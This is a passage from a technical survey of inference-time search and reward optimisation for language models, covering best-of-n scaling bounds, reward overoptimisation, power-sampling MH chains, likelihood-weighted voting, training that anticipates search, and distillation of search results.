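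Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A policy at a KL divergence of K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. Together the limits give

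gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, for both best-of-n and tilting.

For best-of-n, K grows with log n, so the useful n grows as a power of M. The theory's upper and lower bounds put that power between one half and one, so ten times as many comparisons support an n 3 to 10 times as large. The rule does not give a safe n directly because p is unknown.

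### Is best-of-n optimal when the reward is wrong?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared error on the base model's responses. They compare best-of-n with a good target policy q*, and measure coverage by

C = E_q*[ q*(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

A larger C means worse coverage. If q* keeps the best tenth of the base model's responses in their original proportions, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of q* by at most about

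C/n + √(n × ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as what q* would return, and it shrinks as n grows. The second arises because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. The reward's average squared error on the responses best-of-n returns is therefore at most n × ε², and its average error is at most the square root of that. In the example, ε² is 0.0072, so at n = 14 the average overestimate could be as high as 0.32, though it is actually 0.08.

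With the best compromise between the two terms, best-of-n has a shortfall of roughly C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3), whereas the smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee is about C^(1/2) × ε. If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.01, these shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-n does worse because n controls both how many responses it examines and how strongly it relies on the reward.

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. Its target is

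p(y | x) × max( 0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β )

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws N responses and finds the λ that makes their average weight equal 1. It then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first that it accepts. Extra draws only bring the output closer to the target.

The weight grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as in the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, the linear rule makes no response more than 6 times as likely, while the tilted distribution can make one 148 times as likely. In the example, the linear target at β = 0.05 returns a flawed response 5% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.85, however many responses it draws. The tilted distribution's average true reward is at most 0.76 for any β. But best-of-14 averages 0.87,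 so the new method mainly protects a developer who doesn't know the right n.

The experiments show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n on three benchmarks, with four reward models each, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model and 8,192 samples. InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 8 of the 12 cases, often by less than the margin of error. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. They used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but fixed n at a very large value. The tasks also had right-or-wrong answers, for which a well-tuned best-of-n is, in theory, already nearly optimal.

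Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion because they use win rate and pairwise ranking errors instead of average true reward and squared error. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare responses with very large errors, which hardly affect win rate. The two analyses are compatible. If flawed responses in the example had a true reward of −100, best-of-14's win rate would stay the same, but its average true reward would fall from 0.87 to −5.9. Huang and colleagues' analysis is therefore more relevant to a developer worried about rare, severe failures.

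Best-of-n still degrades at large n under the new measures. To address this, Sriraman and Block propose a simple form of regularised best-of-n that draws N responses, keeps the top 1/M of them by proxy reward, and returns one of those at random. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as under ordinary sampling, so N can grow safely. In the example, M = 10 with a very large pool gives an average true reward of 0.90, slightly better than best-of-14. Choosing M still requires some knowledge of the reward model's errors, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n is easy to tune.

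### Finding the point where quality peaks

As n grows, the true reward of best-of-n approaches that of the responses with the highest proxy scores. If those responses are worse than what a moderate n returns, the true reward must eventually fall. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as the search gets stronger: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

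Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but some bounded rewards produce more. Suppose a response is good only if its proxy rank is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, quality has at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises.

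HedgeTune, their method for setting search strength, looks for the peak. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer. The method converts proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. For best-of-n it then solves

∫₀¹ r*(u) × (1 + n·log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r*(u) is the true reward at rank u. The left side is the slope of the average true reward as n changes. In the example the solution is 13.6, which rounds to 14. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune adjusts β until the true reward and the proxy rank are uncorrelated among the responses that the search returns.

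HedgeTune's calibration set must include the rare flawed responses that make a larger n harmful. A set of 200 responses from the example has a 37% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then not limit n. A single setting for all prompts also cannot adjust for those on which the reward model is unusually poor.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small proxy reward models trained on the preferences of a stronger one. Where the true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen n or β kept it at its peak. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best setting was no search. In a controlled test, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of responses. Soft best-of-n with the right β then beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n = 50 onwards.

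### Changing the score

Other remedies make the score harder to exploit. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unusual responses, on the theory that reward models make their worst mistakes on text unlike their training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network's squared prediction error on a new response measures how unusual that response is, and the search subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward.

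They trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
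| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K and raises the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model works best, so the penalty there is compensating for a reward model that contributes little. A case study by Yu and colleagues suggests how the penalty works. A long, wrong solution that omitted the required answer line had the highest reward of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. They think the missing line made the solution look unusual. The penalty therefore detects unfamiliar text rather than bad text, so it could also reject an unusually good answer.

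Another version of regularised best-of-n, by Jinnai and colleagues, favours responses close to the others in the pool. Yu and colleagues object that its computation grows with the square of n, because it compares every pair of responses. A simpler variant adds the base model's log-probability to the reward, so the power distribution replaces the base model in the target.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) build on that variant in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They combine any number of reward models and language models by weighting each one's score. They choose the weights and the tempering power α that give the highest average true reward on 200 questions with known answers. In a test on science questions with an artificial reward model, the fitted weight became negative once the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, because it then favored wrong answers.

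How much a pool of scorers helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, m equally good scorers with correlation η choose correctly between two answers with probability

Φ( √( m / (σ² × (1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function and σ is the noise in each score relative to its signal. With σ = 1, one scorer is right 84% of the time and four independent ones are right 98% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, four reach only 90%, and no number of scorers can exceed 92%.

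Their main experiment scored GSM8K solutions by their likelihoods under four small language models. The fitted combination beat the best simple baseline by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points when a weak model generated the solutions, but had no advantage when the strongest model generated them. For the two weakest generators, most of the weight went to the strongest model, so the search mainly chose solutions with high likelihood under a better model. The experiment included no trained reward model, so it is weak evidence about reward hacking.

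### Several rewards: protection or more flaws to exploit?

Extra rewards can protect the search only if they measure the same thing. Suppose two reward models both score overall quality, and each overrates a different 0.5% of responses. If their errors are independent, both overrate only one response in 40,000, and a pool of 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of containing such a response. Ranking responses by the lower of their two scores then gives strong protection. Averaging the scores protects only against moderate errors. A worthless response that one model scores at 1.2 and the other at 0 averages 0.6 and loses to good responses, but if the first score were 10, the average would be 5 and the response would win.

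Helpfulness and brevity models don't check each other in this way, because a brevity score contains no information about whether an answer is really helpful. In that case, each new objective adds another flaw for the search to exploit. If the example has five rewards, each with an independent 0.5% of flawed responses, and any one flaw can dominate the sum, the best n falls from 14 to 6.

Search can also worsen qualities that no reward measures. Lu and Jiang's covariance formula applies to these qualities too. If accuracy is unscored and higher-scoring responses tend to be less accurate, search lowers accuracy even when every reward model is perfect. MAHALO's results showed this effect when guiding a frozen model toward accuracy alone made its maths explanations less engaging.

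Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested several reward models under both best-of-n and PPO. Their model, SMORM, is a shared network with two outputs, one that learns from pairwise preferences in the usual Bradley–Terry way and one that predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, n went up to 405, and a larger reward model served as the true reward.

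| Reward model | True reward under best-of-n | True reward under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, also trained to generate text | falls | rises |
| ODIN, separates quality from length | rises slightly | falls |
| Separate preference and attribute models | rises, but less than with preferences alone | rises |
| SMORM | rises most | rises most |

Adding a separate attribute model made best-of-n worse than using the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak and its errors affected the combined score. Joint training avoided this problem. SMORM's preference output worked about as well alone as the average of both outputs, so the benefit seems to come mostly from what the shared network learns from the attribute ratings, rather than from using one score to offset another's errors during the search. The true reward was a single overall score, so the test does not show whether any individual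 quality got worse.

### Signs of trouble

In a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert explains that during training the reward usually keeps climbing while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline. The answers often become longer and sound more confident without becoming more helpful. Some models also repeat rare tokens that happen to get high rewards.

A developer can look for the same pattern in a search before deployment. One pool of N responses per prompt is enough to estimate the results for every smaller n. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the probability that the response in position i is the best of n random ones is

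C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's held-out score, which comes from an independent judge, by this probability gives an estimate of quality at that n. Because high-ranked responses get nearly all the weight at large n, the judge can skip most of the pool. With N = 512 and n = 64, the top 40 responses account for more than 99% of the weight.

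If the proxy score keeps rising with n while the held-out score levels off, the extra search is mostly finding errors in the proxy. If the held-out score peaks, the n at that peak is the largest worth using. It helps to plot each objective separately, including any the search does not optimise.

Average length belongs on the same plot, but controlling it is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, a length correction did not prevent it and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones. ODIN, designed to separate length from quality, still failed under PPO.

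### Is search or training more exposed?

Training can go much further wrong than best-of-n because it has no limit like n on how much more likely it can make a response. Best-of-1,000 stays within 5.9 nats of the base model, while the GRPO model in the RMOD experiments reached 336. Best-of-n is protected by the limited strength of its search, so guided generation, which makes a choice at every block, has much less protection. QAlign's safeguard is instead its fixed target.

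A KL penalty does not always stop training from exploiting errors in the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses proxy rewards with extreme outliers. Suppose the chance that a base-model response scores above R is exp(−√R). A policy could return a response scoring 1,000,000 in 0.1% of cases and otherwise copy the base model. This would raise its average proxy reward by 1,000 at a KL divergence of about 1 nat. Best-of-1,000 would typically select a response scoring only about 48. For rewards of this kind, Zhang and colleagues prove that best-of-n's expected proxy reward grows no faster than a power of log n. They recommend training with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. Their experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate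 attacks on the reward, so it is unclear how often ordinary reward models have this problem. Training would also have to sample an extreme outlier before it could reinforce it.

The evidence does not favour search over reinforcement learning when both raise the proxy reward by the same amount. Gao and colleagues found similar losses for both methods and a higher peak for reinforcement learning. The opposite results for GRM and ODIN show that a reward model can be safe for one method and unsafe for the other. An error in search is easier to undo, because a developer can lower n or replace the reward model immediately. A trained policy, including one trained to imitate the search, keeps what it learned from the faulty reward.

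## When search gains last: coverage, response length and earlier training

Even with a perfect reward, a search cannot return a response that the base model never generates. Any rule that picks one of n independent samples, including best-of-n, returns a given kind of response at most n times as often as the base model does. If the base model follows a certain plan in 1 of every 1,000 responses, picking from 16 samples returns a response that follows it at most 1.6% of the time.

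### How many candidates a long response needs

Kurennoy and colleagues prove a theorem about the number of candidates. Suppose a search draws complete responses independently from a proposal distribution, such as the base model, and should return a sample from some target distribution. The critical number of candidates is roughly

exp( KL(target ‖ proposal) )

With a right-or-wrong reward and a very small β, the target contains only right responses. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/s), where s is the base model's success rate, so the critical number is 1/s. When s is small, 1/s draws still have about a 37% chance of containing no right response. If a model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, the critical number is about 3 for 10 steps, 194 for 50 steps and 38,000 for 100 steps.

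Small differences also add up when the target is less extreme. In the earlier two-policy example of token-by-token decoding, the target's divergence from the decoder is ½ log(16/15), or 0.032 nats. If a response consists of many independent repetitions of this example, the total divergence is 0.032 nats times the number of repetitions.

| Repetitions | KL divergence (nats) | Critical number of candidates | Candidates for an error of about 5% |
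|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 25 | 1,700 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 16,000 | 23 million |

The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses. At the critical number, even the best selection rule leaves an error that approaches 50% as the response grows longer. The last column is only a rough guide because it applies the theorem's limiting formula to responses of finite length. In this limit, MH with complete redraws and importance resampling both reach the smallest possible error, so no other way of choosing from the same pool would reduce it.

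The theorem covers only methods that choose among complete, independent responses. If a search could correct each repetition separately, two candidates per repetition would reduce the total divergence for 300 repetitions from 9.7 nats to 0.59, while generating about twice as much text as a single response. Real responses can't be split into independent parts like this, because later text depends on earlier text. Still, the example shows why methods that keep and revise parts of a response can help most when responses are long.

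### Why a chain keeps a wrong plan

An MH chain that rewrites endings can use this advantage only if it revises the right parts. A long solution usually depends on a few early decisions, such as whether to prove a claim by induction or by contradiction. Most of the later tokens carry out the chosen plan, so rewriting from a late point changes the details but leaves a wrong plan intact.

Suppose the model settles on a plan at token 50. The block-wise power sampler makes ten rewrites per block of 192 tokens, each starting from a random position in the text so far. During the first block, an average of 2.6 of the ten rewrites start early enough to change the plan. By the tenth block the average is 0.26, although the text is only then long enough to show whether the plan works. A rewrite with a new opening also has to compete against text that the chain has already improved, while its own continuation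 is still unrefined.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, choose the cuts differently. They use the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model finds several continuations plausible:

h_t = −Σ_v p(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) × log p(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

Entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so the sampler favors cuts where entropy rises. The probability of cutting at token t is proportional to the increase h_t − h_{t−1} raised to the fourth power, and is zero if entropy did not increase. A cut is therefore 16 times as likely at a rise of 2 nats as at a rise of 1 nat. The acceptance rule corrects for these unequal probabilities, so the target stays the same. The sampler already computes the next-token probabilities, so finding the cuts takes no extra passes through the model.

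To test whether entropy rises mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues cut solutions to MATH500 problems at some of the largest and smallest rises and generated 16 new endings from each cut. There were 63% as many distinct final answers as endings after large rises, and 47% as many after small ones. Entropy is therefore a useful but rough signal, since even cuts at small rises often led to different answers.

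They also prove an advantage over uniform cuts in a simplified model where a solution is a path through a nearly symmetric tree and entropy rises only at the branches. With k decisions per path, their chain needs a number of steps roughly proportional to k. A chain with uniform cuts needs at least on the order of T/b steps, where T is the length and b is the position of the first decision. For 3,000 tokens, eight decisions and a first decision at token 10, the bounds are 8 and 300 steps, ignoring constant factors.

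The table shows the effect on accuracy in percent.

| Model | MATH500, low temperature | MATH500, uniform cuts | MATH500, entropy cuts | AIME 2026, uniform cuts | AIME 2026, entropy cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.3 | 67.4 | 71.9 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.3 | 73.1 | 79.0 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.3 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
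| Phi-4-mini | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

The gain on MATH500 is 4.5 to 5.9 points for the two Qwen2.5 models but less than a point for the other three. The new chain was also compared with best-of-n, which draws several responses and keeps the most likely, using the same number of generated tokens. The chain scored higher in all six comparisons when best-of-n used ordinary sampling, and in five of six when it used a low temperature. Using better cuts therefore partly answers the earlier objection that power sampling does no better than best-of-n.

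Using entropy to choose where to resample can also save time. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips blocks where entropy never passes a threshold, starts rewrites just before uncertain tokens and draws five candidates at each step. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler. It had the best or joint best accuracy in 5 of 9 combinations of model and benchmark, but those scores came from single runs with the best of four thresholds. Over eight runs, only the gains on MATH500 were statistically significant, so the main benefit is speed.

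The fastest version rewrites only the current block, so it cannot fix a bad plan in an earlier one. On science questions it scored 38.4%, compared with 42.4% for a slower version that can rewrite anything. On code the fastest version scored higher, at 62.2% to 60.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to coding errors being more local. Both versions leave out the correction for unevenly chosen positions, so neither converges exactly to the power distribution.

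### Where power sampling fails

A sampling chain can move well and still target a poor distribution. In the AIME tests where Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 16.7% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 13.8% and 13.3%. Each year has only 30 problems, so the 2024 gap is about two problems, and the greedy result comes from a single run. With Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored below greedy decoding in both years.

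Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The target may be part of the cause, because the model gives repeated text high probability. The sampler may also have failed to escape loops. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues report more favourable results on AIME 2026, where even uniform cuts beat low temperature for all five models. But their baselines were much weaker. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.2% with ordinary sampling, against about 20% in Zhang and colleagues' tests on earlier years. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the problems, temperatures and length limits all differed, but a sampler has more room to improve on a weak baseline.

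Favoring likely responses causes a different problem when a developer combines responses by voting. Suppose three responses give the right answer, with probability 0.10 each, and one response with probability 0.15 gives a wrong answer. The other 55 responses have probability 0.01 each and all give different wrong answers. The right answer has 30% of the probability, so it wins a vote over many draws. At α = 4, its share rises to 37%, but the share of the most likely wrong answer rises to 63%. A single draw is now more likely to be right than before, but a vote over many draws gives the wrong answer.

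Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in real models. In one representative setting, sharpening raised the typical probability of a correct response from 0.433 to 0.464, but the right answer's typical lead over its strongest competitor fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

Their main experiment drew eight ordinary responses per problem and weighted each vote by the response's likelihood cubed. This estimates a vote under the power distribution at α = 4 without sampling from that distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems.

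| Model | One response | Plain vote | Likelihood-weighted vote | SoftSat vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |

The largest loss was 18.5 points. The weighted vote did worse than the plain one in seven of nine settings across mathematics, physics and code, and both exceptions were on code.

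The effect of the same α also varies widely between problems. If two responses differ by 1 nat in log-likelihood, their weights differ by a factor of 20, but a difference of 10 nats gives a factor of about 10¹³, so one response determines the result of the vote. Eight samples then provide little more information than one. The Nemotron score is even lower than that of a single response, which suggests that the model's most likely responses were worse than average. Length may be part of the reason, since short responses tend to be more likely.

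SoftSat, the remedy from Yang and colleagues, replaces the raw likelihood with a response's rank u among the samples for the same problem. Before a final adjustment of the scale, the weight is

exp( 1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))² )

The weight grows with likelihood rank until u = 0.75, then stays constant. With eight responses of different likelihoods, the top three get equal weight and the least likely gets about two thirds as much. SoftSat beat the plain vote in five of nine settings, tied in one and lost the other three by at most 1.0 point. Its largest gain was 1.5 points, so its main benefit is preventing the damage. A plain vote is a reasonable default for developers who don't want to tune anything.

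Because these votes reused ordinary samples, the 18.5-point loss may not apply to samples from a power sampler. Yang and colleagues found that a weighted version of one such sampler gave the same answer as repeated runs on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But accuracy on those questions was about 91%, so there were few chances to see the disagreements that matter on hard problems.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) explain much of the mixed record. They compared likelihood with correctness for eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, using models from three families. Across the questions in a benchmark, answers with higher likelihood were often more likely to be correct, perhaps because models answer easy questions both confidently and correctly. But a search compares responses to the same question, and among those the average correlation between likelihood and correctness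 was close to zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where power sampling has had many of its successes.

The correlation within a question was higher when more of the model's responses to it were right. Likelihood is therefore least useful on hard questions, where a developer most needs help. Zenn and Geiping also voted over samples from a power sampler, which mostly raised accuracy on MATH500 but lowered it in most cases on two other benchmarks. No decoding method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across benchmarks, even when they chose each method's best setting after seeing the results. A developer who wants to use likelihood as a reward should check the correlation within individual prompts, because a good correlation over a whole dataset can be misleading.

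### Searching with a model that has already had reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and search can also work together. If training reached the tilted distribution for a reward r at strength β₁, a search on the trained model that tilts it by exp(r/β₂) gives

p(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) × (1/β₁ + 1/β₂) )

before normalisation. With β₁ and β₂ both 0.2, the combined β is 0.1, so the search doubles the pressure on the same reward and on its errors. A search with a different reward instead adds a new objective to the trained one. That can work well, provided the training has not made responses that satisfy the new objective too rare.

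Responses often become somewhat less varied after reinforcement learning. In 16 responses per AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings from Qwen3-4B-Base and 3.2 from its GRPO-trained version. The number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 to 8.0. The table gives their pass@k percentages on 120 AIME problems, including more budgets and a larger model.

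| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

Repeated attempts still help the trained models greatly, and these models stay ahead of the base models until somewhere between 128 and 256 attempts. In this case, a developer who has a reliable checker and can sample 16 or 64 responses should therefore search with the trained model.

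Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found a similar pattern for code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. The chance of solving a test problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of solving it within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. With a sparser reward, 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, both figures fell well below those of the original model, to 9.2% and 22.7%.

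### Training that anticipates the search

Developers who plan to use best-of-k can train for its result. Max@k is the expected reward of the best of k responses, which is the same as pass@k when the reward is right-or-wrong. Bagirov and colleagues estimate its gradient from a group of n responses by crediting each response with the best reward in every subset of k responses that contains it.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and k is 2. Each response's credit is the sum of the higher reward in every pair that includes it, divided by six, the total number of pairs. The credits are 0.35, 0.35, 0.37 and 0.50. Their average is 0.39, so only the top response gets a positive signal once training subtracts the average. Ordinary GRPO would also reinforce the response with reward 0.6, because the average reward is 0.575. Training for max@k therefore puts less pressure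 on the model to make every response decent. Bagirov and colleagues also adapt the estimate to common training methods that reuse responses for several updates, after the model that produced them has changed slightly.

With right-or-wrong rewards and success rate s, the slope of pass@k with respect to s is k(1 − s)^(k−1). At k = 8, the slope is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training for the search therefore concentrates on hard problems and gives very little weight to those that eight attempts would almost certainly solve.

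The table compares this training with ordinary GRPO that used the same number of updates per batch. It gives the average percentage of tests passed by the best response.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 response | CodeContests, 128 responses | LiveCodeBench, 1 response | LiveCodeBench, 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one pass over the data | 40.1 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
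| GRPO, four passes | 40.4 | 70.3 | 34.7 | 62.7 |
| max@k, one pass | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

After one pass, training for max@k gained 1.7 and 0.8 points with 128 responses but lost 3.1 and 0.5 points with one response. Longer ordinary training did better still on LiveCodeBench, so reinforcement learning does not always reduce the value of a large search. The clearest success was on a set of basic Python problems, where max@k training raised the best-of-128 score from 61.9% to 71.0%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. One alternative was a version of inference-aware fine-tuning (Chow and colleagues) that rewards only the best response in each group. With 128 responses, it scored below the untrained model on four of the five benchmarks.

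These methods anticipate one search with one reward. InfAlign, which ranks responses against the base model's own, goes further by transforming those ranks before training to suit the planned search. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, point out that its training algorithm works only for best-of-n and similar searches, for win rates, and for a single reward. They propose an objective for several:

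g( R₁, R₂, … ) − β · KL( π ‖ p )

Here π is the model being trained, and R_i is the average value of reward i after the search for that reward. The function g can be a weighted sum of the R_i values or the lowest of them.

Their example shows why this differs from training on a sum of rewards. Each response is a number y between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Without a KL penalty, training on the equal-weight sum gives a model that always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on both rewards. Search cannot improve it, because all its responses are the same. If the developer instead trains for best-of-2 on whichever reward the user picks, the optimal model spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. A single response scores 0.67 on average, but the better of two averages 0.83. For larger searches, the optimal model puts more of its answers near 0 and 1.

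The usual GRPO update does not fit this objective, because the value of a response depends on what else the model tends to produce. Takakura and colleagues therefore use a group of samples to estimate how much making each response slightly more likely would improve the result after search. Their method, non-linear GRPO, uses that estimate as the reward for the next update. The researchers prove that an idealised version converges to the best policy for searches like best-of-n, and report a better Pareto front in experiments with several objectives. The developer must choose the rewards and the type of search before training, and so loses some freedom to change objectives later.

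### Checks to run before relying on search

The most useful check is the success rate as a function of n. If a trusted judge accepts c of N responses to a prompt on every objective, the chance that n of them include an acceptable one is

1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two acceptable responses in a pool of 256, best-of-16 would have one to choose from 12% of the time. If there are none in 256, the true success rate is probably below 1.2%, and 16 draws would succeed less than about 17% of the time.

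Plotting this curve next to the success rate of the response that the search returns can show why a search falls short. If the first curve is high and the second is low, the pool contains good responses but the selection rule misses them. If both are low and flat, a better reward will not help, and the developer needs a different proposal, a guided search or more training. The results should also show prompts that need long answers separately, because an average dominated by short answers can hide the exponential growth in compute as answers get longer.

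The log for an MH chain should include rejected cut positions as well as accepted ones, because the opening of a response can stop changing for two reasons that need different remedies. If few cuts fall early in the response, the chain needs a different rule for choosing positions. If many do but almost none are accepted, this suggests that new openings are rejected because the current text is already refined, so several chains with different openings may work better than one longer chain. The log should also show how many accepted changes alter the final answer, and how many responses repeat themselves or stop without giving an answer.

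The last check is the diversity of the pool. For reasoning tasks, the developer can start by counting the different openings and final answers. With several objectives, the spread of each score among responses to the same prompt matters more. If all 64 candidates have nearly the same safety score, changing the weight on safety will have almost no effect on which one is chosen. These measurements apply only to the model that produced the pool, so the developer has to repeat them after every round of training.

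## Training the model on what the search found

A developer who expects many similar prompts can run a search once on a set of training prompts and fine-tune the model on the results, a step known as distillation. If it works, a single response generated without search comes close to what the search would have returned. Most methods train only on the final responses, although a search also produces pairs of accepted and rejected responses and a full record of what it tried, in order.

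### Final responses as training data

The simplest procedure is supervised fine-tuning. The developer runs the search on each training prompt, saves the response it returns, and adjusts the weights to make the saved responses more probable. When a program can check answers, the search can simply draw several responses and discard the wrong ones. The remaining responses are exact samples from the limit of the tilted distribution as β goes to zero.

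Dai and Du point out that pooling these responses gives easy prompts more weight. With 16 draws per prompt, a prompt the model solves 80% of the time supplies about 13 examples, while one it solves 5% of the time supplies 0.8 on average. Keeping the same number of responses per prompt corrects much of this imbalance. It doesn't help with prompts the model never solves, because they supply no examples.

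A developer using an MH chain also has to decide which response to save. A late response from each chain is an approximate draw from the tilted distribution. QAlign's usual output reflects agreement among the responses in the chain, so training on it would remove minority answers.

### Spreading over the outputs or concentrating on some

Let s be the distribution of responses that the search returns and q the model in training. Fine-tuning on the search's outputs minimises the forward KL divergence:

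KL(s ‖ q) = E_s[ log s(y | x) ] − E_s[ log q(y | x) ]

The first average does not depend on q, so minimising the divergence means maximising the likelihood of the saved responses. The penalty is large when q gives almost no probability to a response the search returns, so the model learns to spread its probability over all the responses the search returns. On-policy training, in which the model generates its own responses and receives feedback on them, usually minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ s), which penalises the model less for leaving out some good responses.

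The difference matters when the model cannot match s exactly. Suppose a response has two halves, each written in a helpful or a cautious style. The search returns a fully helpful response 49% of the time, a fully cautious one 49% of the time, and each of the two mixtures 1% of the time. If the model has to choose the style of each half independently, the best forward-KL solution chooses each style with 50% probability, so 50% of its responses are mixtures. The best reverse-KL solution writes about 95% of responses entirely in one style, 5% as mixtures, and almost none entirely in the other style. A real language model can make the second half depend on the first, so the contrast is usually milder.

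### Best-of-n distillation

The distribution of best-of-n has a known formula, so both divergences are available for it. Sessa and colleagues combine them in BOND. If b is the best-of-n distribution, they minimise

(1 − γ) · KL(b ‖ q) + γ · KL(q ‖ b)

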